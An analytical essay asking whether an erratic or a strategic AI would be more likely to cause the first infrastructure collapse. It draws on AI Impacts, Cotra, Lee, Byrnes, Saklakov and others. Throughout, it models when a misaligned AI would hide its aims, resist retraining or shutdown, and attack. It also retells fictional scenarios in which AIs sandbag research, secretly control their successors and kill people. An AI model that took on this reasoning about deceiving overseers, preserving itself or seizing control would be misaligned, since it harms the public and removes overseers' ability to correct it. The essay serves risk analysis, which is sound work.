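# Would the first AI-caused infrastructure collapse come from an erratic system rather than a strategic one?

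## The forecast and the steps it rests on

An infrastructure collapse is a failure of power, communications, water, logistics or computing that is too widespread or lasts too long for normal repair to contain. One forecast holds that the first collapse caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would more probably come from an erratic system that was not planning ahead than from a strategic one. This differs from the disaster that writers on the dangers of AI often imagine, in which a calculating machine turns against its makers. AI depends on electricity, chips and repair work that people provide. An AI with hostile long-term aims would therefore have reason to keep these supplies intact until it could do without people, while an erratic system would not be restrained in this way.

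Two imaginary agents illustrate the difference between an erratic system and a strategic one. Both buy and schedule electricity for a large data centre, run on servers inside it, and have found a way into the regional grid's control systems. The first has been told to keep the site's power bill down. On a day of high prices, it disconnects other customers to lower the price. The grid's frequency swings out of range, power stations trip one after another, and the region loses power. Some days later, the data centre's backup generators run out of fuel and the agent stops too. It had never accounted for its own servers' dependence on the grid. The second agent wants to escape human control. It has the same access but never uses it. For years it pays the bills and reports faults promptly, because all its plans require those servers to be running next year and no machines can yet replace the line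 crews.

The first agent's blackout is an erratic failure, meaning harm from an AI that was not carrying out a long-term plan. The harm may result from error, inconsistency, a narrow goal or the AI's ignorance of its own situation. The blackout is also a self-undermining catastrophe, meaning a disaster that destroys or disables what the AI that caused it needs to continue or to reach its aims. The second agent is a strategic AI, which pursues a lasting aim, predicts how its actions will affect it, and delays acting when delay serves the aim.

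### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI systems depend on infrastructure that people run.
2. A strategic AI knows this, and so spares that infrastructure until it can replace the people.
3. An erratic system does not take its dependence into account, so the dependence does not hold it back.
4. AI systems gain enough access to wreck infrastructure before they become self-sufficient.
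5. Therefore, if an AI causes a collapse in the period between, an erratic cause is more likely than a strategic one.

The first two steps make up the self-dependence argument, that a misaligned AI has reason to spare the human-run systems it needs to keep running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answered that the AI in that scenario would doom itself too. It could keep running only as long as its machines lasted, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make replacement chips.

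AI Impacts was writing about an AI killing everyone, and the forecast extends its point about dependence to infrastructure collapse. The point is weaker there, because most engineers would survive even a terrible blackout and would want to restore power. An AI running on servers in Oregon would also lose little from a blackout in Italy. Dependence gives a strategic AI a strong reason not to destroy the whole industrial system but a weaker reason not to break part of it, so its restraint is most credible for the largest collapses.

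The fourth step compares two dates. One is the arrival of self-sufficient AI, which Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She defines it as AI systems that operate enough machines and industry to survive and multiply if all humans vanished. In an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says this would take factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to work them, with no mental or physical labour from people. She thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years.

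The date when AI could seriously harm infrastructure looks closer, at least for electricity. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that the grid now operates second by second, faster than a human operator can respond. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing other tools with Amazon, which one of its engineers describes in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* as augmenting human oversight. Advising an operator gives AI far less control than opening circuit breakers would, so these projects are better evidence that AI is gaining access to the grid than that it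 already has enough access to cause harm.

A grid can be harmed without a hostile plan. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and raised the number of operators with AI. Performance began to slip because the operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. A data centre can also disturb the grid without anyone entering a control room. The opinion piece *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) recounts how more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, dropped away in seconds. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so a sudden loss of demand can strain it much as a sudden loss of power stations does. An agent that only schedules computing work would therefore have some influence over the grid.

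### Misalignment, instrumental goals and the treacherous turn

An AI is misaligned when it pursues a goal other than the one its makers intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the risk as the pursuit of such a goal with superhuman competence. For discussions of AI takeover, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Both descriptions fit the second agent easily but the first one badly, since nothing was steering towards the blackout it caused. An account of AI danger that covered only wrong goals would miss that blackout.

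Instrumental goals are things an agent seeks because they help it get something else. Money is a common example for people, and the forecast depends on survival being another for AI systems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from changes, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these tendencies in, because being destroyed would stop a system's progress towards almost any objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the reasoning as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that capable agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones.

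Philosophers disagree about how far the instrumental convergence thesis holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that power-seeking AI threatens human existence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but suspects that it has little predictive value except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

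The forecast requires a strategic AI to prefer that its own servers keep running, which is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. If he is right, hostile strategic AIs may also be rare, which helps the forecast because fewer of them could cause a collapse. Tarsney's doubt applies more directly. The forecast predicts that strategic AIs will wait in the years before self-sufficiency, when most AI systems will be nowhere near absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, similarly concedes that an argument giving the direction of an incentive but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". An AI with a reason to spare the grid could have a stronger reason to attack it.

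The treacherous turn is also Bostrom's idea. In it, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and defects once it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of good aims. In the usual version, the AI waits because people could still stop it. Its dependence on human workers is a separate reason to wait, and could last longer, because an AI able to defeat every human opponent would still need the line crews.

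### Capability, coherence and patience

A strategic AI needs a good deal of capability, coherence and patience. Capability is what a system can get done. Coherence is how consistently its actions serve one goal, both within an attempt and across attempts. Patience is how much weight it gives to distant results. A system can fall short on any one of these while doing well on the others, so people who frame the forecast as a contrast between a "weak" AI and a "strategic" one conflate three separate properties.

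Hägele and colleagues have a way to measure coherence apart from capability. They put the same task to a model many times over and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an operator asks an agent thirty times which of four power lines to disconnect. The error is all bias if the agent picks the same wrong line every time, while much of it is variance if the answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no pattern. For example, a model with a total error of 10, of which 3 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.3. A more capable model with a total error of 2, of which 1.5 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.75. The more capable model makes far fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

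Erratic failure covers more than error-incoherence. If the agent with the power bill blacked out the region every time someone reran that day, its error would be pure bias, but it would still have had no long-term plan.

Economists and computer scientists represent patience with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The value of a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99, but less than a hundredth of one per cent when γ is 0.9. A trading agent could therefore be highly capable and perfectly coherent but still impatient. With a low discount factor, it could black out a region to improve tonight's balance, even if it predicted that its servers would fail next week.

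Researchers can measure something like this in existing models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum one to sixty months later. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Curves of this shape fitted larger models better than smaller ones, which *Utility Engineering* interprets as a sign that larger models give the future considerable weight. But choices about hypothetical money are weak evidence about whether an agent would abandon its current task to preserve its electricity supply for next year.

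Haste can also come from an agent's situation. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of delay across biology, economics and machine learning, distinguishes intrinsic impatience from other sources of discounting. Its rule is that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than discounting reduces its value. By that rule, even a patient AI may act at once if it expects its operators to replace it next month.

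Patience alone also doesn't make an AI wait. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that can either live with a constant risk of shutdown or accept a one-off penalty to seize control. If the penalty is not too high, the far-sighted agents are the ones that seize control immediately. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. He also assumes that the AI then keeps collecting its reward without human help, which is why patience favours attack in the model.

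An AI system could also go wrong through bad judgement. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, points out that a system could be superintelligent at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics, much as some Nobel laureates have held very foolish beliefs outside their field. He imagines a thousand AIs secretly plotting against humanity, each guessing how many years of preparation it needs. The guesses average ten years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident plotter attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten plotters, the first attack comes after around 7.5 years, which is still too early. He stresses that the numbers are invented. He was writing about warning shots, which are harmful but survivable events that lead people to take the risk of a larger AI catastrophe more seriously. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier put the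 topic up for discussion in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*

Titotal's premature plotter complicates the forecast because it is a strategic AI that attacks long before it is ready. It counts as strategic because it has a lasting aim and waits for its moment. If it wrecked the grid because it mistakenly believed its robots could run the power stations, its long-term plan would have led to a self-undermining catastrophe. An early collapse that ruins the AI responsible is therefore not enough to show that the cause was erratic.

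### A claim about order

The forecast is only that an erratic collapse would come before a strategic one, so a person can accept it and still think any collapse unlikely. It would hold even if the yearly chance were one in ten thousand for an erratic collapse and one in a million for a strategic one. It excludes human-directed misuse, meaning harm that a person or state intended and used AI to cause. A government that used AI to black out an enemy's cities would have little need of those cities' power stations, so the self-dependence argument would not apply to it.

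Even as a comparison, the argument is incomplete, because it gives a reason why a strategic AI would seldom attack but doesn't show that an erratic one would often cause a collapse. Damaging a grid beyond normal repair may require many correct actions in a row, against protective equipment designed to contain single mistakes, and an erratic system may be bad at that. Operators can also catch erratic behaviour in testing and refuse the system access, while a strategic AI that behaves well during the tests gets through. The conclusion therefore also depends on erratic systems with access that lets them cause harm being common and competent enough for their accidents to outnumber the rare deliberate attacks.

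## What AI systems need from people, and for how long

How much a strategic AI's need for people restrains it depends partly on how soon it would be harmed if they stopped working. If everyone on Earth vanished while a large data centre was running normally, its power could fail within days, but its chips might last for years. The loss of the factories that made them would affect the data centre only once too many chips had worn out.

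### How long each link would last

Electricity would probably fail first. Automatic equipment makes many of the adjustments that keep a grid in balance, so the power wouldn't fail as soon as operators left the control rooms. Trouble would start when a storm brought down a line and nobody rerouted the power or sent a crew. Estimates of how long this would take are informal and vary widely. Some people expect grids to collapse within days and leave data centres without power after two weeks at most. Others point out that hydroelectric and nuclear stations can run for weeks or months without attention. But a working station is little use to a distant data centre once the grid between them has failed, and nuclear reactors usually shut down automatically when they lose their grid connection.

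Coal and gas stations also need fuel, and would stop when their stocks ran out or the pipelines lost pressure. The data centre's backup generators would run only until they used up their diesel. The servers also need cooling, because nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat. If the pumps and fans stopped, the servers would soon have to shut down, even with plenty of power.

Spare parts might last for months or years. AI Impacts points out that a grid has many parts that can break, and that somebody has to manufacture each replacement. Large sites keep spares and duplicate their most important equipment, so how long they could keep running would depend on what broke first. For example, a worn seal on a cooling pump could stop a building full of working chips.

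AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large AI models, lasts about five to seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks GPUs can last for decades, especially if an AI that couldn't replace them kept them cool and free of dust. We can't tell from either estimate when the AI would stop. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, it would still have 48 per cent after seven years and 12 per cent after twenty. It could also get more out of the remaining chips by compressing itself into a smaller model that needs less hardware, as Cotra notes.

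Of the things AI systems need from people, chip manufacturing is the one they could do without for longest and would find hardest to rebuild. According to AI Impacts, a few companies in different parts of the world dominate each step. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. In his Asterisk debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants.

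If Lee's guess and the AI Impacts figure are both right, most of an AI's chips would wear out before it could make new ones, but if Byrnes is right about the chips, it might barely replace them in time. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a well-kept processor lasts.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

For these reasons, AI Impacts says that murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI, at least one with long-term goals. It accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run the grid and make chips by itself, but argues that the AI could be confident of this only after trying. Otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, since few people could repair a power station's turbine without long training.

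The AI could practise making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid first, but AI Impacts thinks that people would notice. That kind of work is much easier to spot than an AI's lies about its aims, which may be very hard to catch. AI Impacts is assuming that people would find the practice alarming, but companies are paying for it. Meta is testing robots on data-centre maintenance because it wants machines to do the work, so an AI could learn a great deal about repair at its owner's request. AI Impacts also gives an extreme case, in which people ask an AI to show that it can reproduce itself by designing self-replicating space probes.

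An AI might instead persuade or force skilled workers to keep working while it learned their jobs. AI Impacts doubts this, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people across the world, which is harder to get than that of a small chosen group. The essay *One does not simply replace the humans* suggests the simpler method of paying them. People already maintain data centres for money, and they will build more for a useful AI. But an AI that paid for help would still need functioning banks, roads and power stations, so it would have a reason to protect infrastructure.

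An AI's dependence on people also affects whether it could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues examined how an AI might do this using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and it would have to keep operating in a collapsing society to reach them.

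Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. That is true only if the AI also controls its own supplies, because it might have only a few weeks on a grid that nobody maintains.

### What an AI could do with what people left behind

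Critics of AI Impacts say it sets the standard too high by asking for proof of self-sufficiency before the attack. An AI could act without a working chip plant if it were confident enough that it could build one before its chips ran out. It would weigh the risk of failing to build one in time against the risk that people would shut it down or launch a rival AI while it waited.

Fuel stockpiles would also last much longer once other demand stopped. Suppose a region has thirty days of fuel and its data centres use 5 per cent of its electricity. If everyone else stopped drawing power, the same fuel could supply the data centres for 600 days. The AI would first have to cut off every unwanted load and keep the grid stable at a twentieth of its usual output, but a system that had planned the attack could have prepared for that.

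One reader complained to AI Impacts that its essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side. The reader asked how a person with as much influence as AIs may soon have, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could help an AI keep running without humans. Such a person could order spare chips, solar panels, batteries and maintenance robots, and every purchase would look like sensible management. A commenter on the copy titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) adds that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

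Byrnes takes the idea further with an example in which everyone has died and the only AI left is about as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, draws power from one solar panel and operates two robots by remote control. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts and scavenge chips and solar panels, and the AI starts another copy of itself with each additional chip and panel. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and if one robot breaks, another can repair it. Byrnes notes that robots without fingers, which students have built for about $20,000, can already vacuum a room and cook a meal.

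He grants that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but he thinks it could use a much simpler process than today's industry, which has spent decades reducing its costs. Machines that draw chip patterns with an electron beam are far easier to build than the most advanced equipment now in use, but they are so slow that no company would make most of its chips with them. An AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with millions of these machines and wait.

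A critic replied that the generators powering the AI would break down within weeks or months, and that it would have no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes had included the solar panel to avoid this problem. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but he expected a resourceful engineer to work around this with car batteries and wire. The critic then admitted missing that the AI didn't use the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

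The concession applies only to an AI that can run on scavenged hardware. The critic expected the first transformative AIs to need far more computing power than Byrnes assumed, and today's largest models run across many linked chips in cooled buildings. *One does not simply replace the humans* similarly argues that ordinary home computers would be a poor substitute for a purpose-built server farm if an AI escaped onto them.

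Byrnes's example also begins with everyone dead, whereas billions of people would still be alive after an infrastructure collapse. They would want the solar panels and batteries for themselves, and could easily overpower two slow robots. The example is a good answer to the claim that an AI could never outlive humanity, but it gives an AI much less reason to risk a collapse that most people would survive.

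### When AI could do without people

Under Cotra's definition, whether AI is self-sufficient depends on the machines already in place as well as the AI's abilities. An AI might be able to operate every robot that a power grid needs, but people might still be doing the repairs and not have built those robots. If those people died, the AI might not manage to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that this gap between abilities and machines would last long. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

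Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is fifty years away, whereas Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 per cent. The main reason for his long forecast is that machines take longer to spread through the physical world than their early success suggests. Six years before the debate, he reported on small wheeled robots delivering lunches at a university in Virginia. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have the robots.

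The two also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects the robots' brains are the main problem. If so, better AI could quickly make use of the thousands of bodies that factories already produce each year. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. People can also work for decades and heal from cuts, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying.

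Lee concedes that an AI could live with such robots if it needed only a thousand of them, because it could repair or replace them constantly, but he objects that an industrial civilisation needs vastly more. Cotra asked him about a halfway stage, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work the AI tells them to. He thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots replaced people entirely, but with tens of millions of workers. Robots might do 99 per cent of most jobs, but the remaining 1 per cent would be scattered across the world, so a mine in Chile that needed a person for one task would need that person to be in Chile.

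Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running also takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She is more optimistic than Lee about how fast the number could fall. Lee sees unwritten knowledge as a barrier, but Cotra expects companies to train AI on it because chip production is so valuable, or future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few willing helpers or people it had coerced. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over while they still depended on human labour. They would then have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them free.

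Robotics news from 2026 supports each of them on a different point. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, and OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm. Both favour Cotra. The average cost of humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to roughly $23,000. The co-founder of one robotics laboratory expects that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

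Lee's doubts about touch and durability are also justified. People can easily find a grain of sand by feel, and robot hands can't match that sensitivity. It is much easier to build a robot that can do a job once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, particularly in a dusty factory or outdoors. More than 60 per cent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data, which are all easier jobs than repairing a power line in a storm.

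Progress inside data centres is also mixed. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components at Meta's sites in Iowa and Ohio. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles. The cabling robots are still slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Microsoft has experimented with using one robotic arm to move cables aside so another can plug in a transceiver, which connects a machine to the network.

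Even complete success would remove only a small part of AI's dependence on people. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 workers. If Cotra's guess is anywhere near right, nearly all the people AI needs work elsewhere, in mines, power stations, factories and transport.

### Local and global collapse

Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and the harm a collapse does to an AI varies with what breaks and where the AI is running. If an AI had copies at twenty equal-sized sites in different regions, a week-long blackout at one site would cut its computing power by 5 per cent for that week, or by about a tenth of one per cent over the year. The other nineteen copies could carry on with anything it was trying to achieve in the world. An AI confined to the site that lost power would stop altogether.

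A worldwide collapse would be very different, even if hardly anyone died. All twenty sites could lose power together, and the engineers restoring it would have good reason to supply hospitals and waterworks before data centres. They might also decide never to switch the AI back on.

Some regional blackouts would harm the AI far more than others. A long blackout in Taiwan wouldn't stop a server in Oregon that day, but it could cut off replacement chips for sites worldwide, because Taiwan's TSMC is the bottleneck in making AI chips. A strategic AI might protect Taiwan's grid but have no selfish reason to spare the grid of a country that makes nothing it needs. For most regional blackouts, then, the self-dependence argument gives little reason to expect an erratic cause rather than a strategic one.

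Automation would weaken the restraint further, one dependency at a time. A data centre with its own reactor, or with enough solar panels and batteries, could keep running through a blackout even if it still relied on people for chips and spare parts. The AI inside could therefore stop needing the public grid years before it stopped needing people. It would still have a reason not to kill everyone, but much less reason to keep the grid running.

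## When a strategic AI would wait, and when it would not

A strategic AI has a reason to wait while it depends on people, but in the meantime its developers might retrain it, replace it or find out what it is planning. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes the dilemma as a choice between attacking before the AI has the resources to win and waiting so long that it never gets to try.

### A simple model of the choice

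Suppose an AI wants to take control from people and can try only once, either now or later. Let p0 be the chance that an attempt now would succeed and p1 the chance that a later one would. Let h be the chance that people replace, retrain or catch the AI in the meantime. It gets to make the later attempt only if it comes through the wait, so it should wait if

(1 − h) × p1 > p0

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these chances. If p0 is 30 per cent and p1 is 50 per cent, the AI should wait as long as h is below 40 per cent. If h is 20 per cent, waiting gives it a 40 per cent chance of success, compared with 30 per cent now. If h is 60 per cent, waiting reduces its chance to 20 per cent, so it should act at once.

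Now suppose the attack would collapse infrastructure. The AI then has to win and also keep running afterwards, so each side of the comparison needs another term. Let s0 be its chance of surviving a collapse now, and s1 its chance of surviving one later, when it has more robots and its own power supply. It should wait if

(1 − h) × p1 × s1 > p0 × s0

If s0 is 0.05 and s1 is 0.5, an AI that attacks now has a 1.5 per cent chance of winning and still running afterwards. A later attack has a 25 per cent chance, if the AI gets to make it. The two options are equally good when h is 94 per cent. Over a five-year wait, a total risk of 40 per cent is about 10 per cent a year, and a total risk of 94 per cent is about 43 per cent a year. With these numbers, dependence on people makes the AI willing to accept more than four times as much risk each year.

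The result depends on the gap between the two survival chances. If the AI had a 50 per cent chance of surviving a collapse today, the break-even point would fall back to 40 per cent. The AI's extra reason to wait therefore shrinks as it acquires its own power supply and repair robots.

The survival terms also apply only to attacks that would collapse infrastructure. An AI might have a quieter plan that leaves the power on, such as bribing officials or taking over a company. If it were sure to survive a quiet victory, a quiet plan with a 2 per cent chance of success would be better for it than a collapse with a 30 per cent chance, because it would survive so few of those collapses. Dependence gives an AI a much stronger reason to avoid wrecking the grid than to avoid attacking people in other ways. The forecast depends only on the reason to avoid wrecking the grid.

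### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the value to the AI of never rebelling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and values resources in direct proportion to their amount. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of everything, and it might not believe them. A cautious AI would settle for less. If the value it placed on resources grew with their square root, a guaranteed quarter would be worth as much to it as an even chance of everything.

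Dependence also reduces the share of resources an AI would accept in exchange for peace. In the example, an attack now that collapses infrastructure has only a 1.5 per cent chance of getting the AI what it wants, so even Forethought's AI would rather have a guaranteed 2 per cent of the resources. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI could also pursue its aims without a takeover, by trading with people, asking for legal rights or arguing publicly for its values. Its writings might go on influencing people even if someone deleted it. The essay's author agreed that takeover looks much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed.

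Saklakov's model includes the option of never attacking, but it gives an AI no reason to wait and attack later, because the risk of shutdown and the losses from seizing control never change. For example, an AI might earn a reward of 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step. Obeying people would then be worth about 50 to it. Seizing control would be worth 99 minus its losses in the fight, so it would attack if those losses were below about 49.

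Now suppose that, after seizing control, the AI had a 2 per cent chance of breaking down at each step because nobody was maintaining its equipment. Seizing control would then be worth at most about 33, and the AI would do better to obey even if it lost nothing in the fight. A fairly small risk of breakdown can reverse the result because it recurs at every step for as long as the AI lasts.

The simple model also treats h as fixed, although h depends on what people know. Saklakov proves that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, and both sides know this, peace cannot last because rational overseers would shut the AI down first. An AI that waits therefore also has to hide its intentions.

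### Two stories in which the AI waits

AI 2027 is a scenario about a race between two fictional AI companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's system, Agent-4, secretly has goals of its own. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will trust it with more work and let it design the next system as long as it appears aligned. Agent-4 holds back on research that would get it replaced by an AI it can't control, then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, so that being replaced no longer threatens its goals.

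By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it lobbies politicians and trades favours instead. The following year, unemployed workers move to special economic zones for very high pay and build factories there, with Agent-5 directing them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. It waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy can run without people, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, with the power staying on throughout.

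Waiting is far from safe even in this story, where it succeeds. Researchers notice signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two of the six had voted the other way, Agent-4 would have lost its chance.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also writes about the dangers of AI, tell a similar story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, reduces its risk of discovery and replacement early on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages in which Sable avoids solving a famous mathematical problem because the proof would attract attention. Later, Sable breaks into the company that made it and overwrites the company's next model with a version it designed.

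Sable then starts to worry about rival AIs. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, Sable looks for ways to weaken human control while preserving the technology it depends on. It settles on a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The virus causes a mild illness and, about a month later, cancer. Treating each patient takes an hour of computing by a smaller version of Sable, and people devote every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months, and factories later build humanoid robots to replace the lost workers. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory, and only then stops needing human technology.

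Sable kills hundreds of millions of people while it still depends on others to maintain its servers. It can do this because it needs only enough workers to keep the machines running. The people it spares have a strong reason to protect the power supply, because their treatment depends on it.

Neither story is strong evidence of what a real AI would do. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting a much better chess player's moves. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Sable's route as one of many and say they chose it partly because it was easy to write (*Why did you pick this setup?*). They add that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*). The long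 period of dependence is therefore not essential to their view. But the stories do show that writers who take hostile AI very seriously can imagine it winning without a blackout.

### An AI that expects to be replaced

Agent-4 and Sable can wait because they control what comes after them. A weaker AI may lack that control. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* considers an AI at roughly 70 to 120 per cent of human ability whose goal would be best served by destroying humanity. It would probably fail if it tried, but its developers may discard it after testing, and more capable AIs with different goals are on the way. If it values success enough, it could do better to act now on a small chance than to wait until it has none.

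In the model, attacking now is also better than waiting when h is high enough. If the AI is 99 per cent certain that it won't last through the wait, waiting gives it a 0.25 per cent chance of winning and surviving. Attacking now gives it a 1.5 per cent chance, even though the collapse would probably destroy it too. An AI in this position could therefore wreck the grid even if it fully understood its dependence on people.

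How often AIs would be in this position depends partly on how training affects their goals. If an AI behaves well only to get high scores, its real goal doesn't affect those scores, so training may leave the goal unchanged. But *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that there is no training pressure to preserve the goal either, so it could change by accident. The AI might try to steer its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but this could be extremely difficult. If AIs learn to attempt a takeover before they learn to protect their goals, the first attempts could be hurried and badly prepared.

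The company could also abandon the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a better model coming out or the board firing the chief executive. The essay suggests that these risks are probably smaller than the risk from training, but the AI can do less about them.

However, replacement may not be a total loss. Suppose h is 60 per cent, all of it from retraining, and the AI expects its retrained version to have the same chance of success but to pursue a goal only half as valuable to it. In the version of the model without a collapse, waiting is now worth (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.5, or 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 from acting now. If retraining destroyed the goal completely, waiting would be worth only 0.2. An AI whose goal changes slowly therefore has less reason to gamble.

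Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether an early AI would make this calculation. One expected some systems to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Another replied that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. The first commenter accepted that such an AI would understand the world well, but not that it would think well about its own values and future versions, because it may never have been trained to do so. This objection matters because h is largely a judgement about the AI's own future. An AI could be excellent at attacking computer networks but have a very poor idea of what next month's training will do to it.

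Even a desperate AI would prefer a quiet plan if it had one with a reasonable chance of working. The danger comes from an AI that has access to a grid and no better way to get what it wants before it runs out of time.

### Short horizons and self-sacrifice

AI Impacts concedes that its argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, so it doesn't apply to the impatient trading agent described earlier. But such an agent also has less reason to seize power, because most of the benefits of power come later. In Saklakov's model, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the same 1 per cent risk of shutdown, obeying is worth about 9.2 and seizing control is worth 9 minus any losses from the fight, so the AI never attacks, even if the fight would cause it no losses.

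An AI with no long-term plan might cause a blackout for an immediate gain. Even if the blackout were completely deliberate, it would count as an erratic failure because the AI had no long-term plan. This case supports the forecast, though partly because of how the forecast defines its categories.

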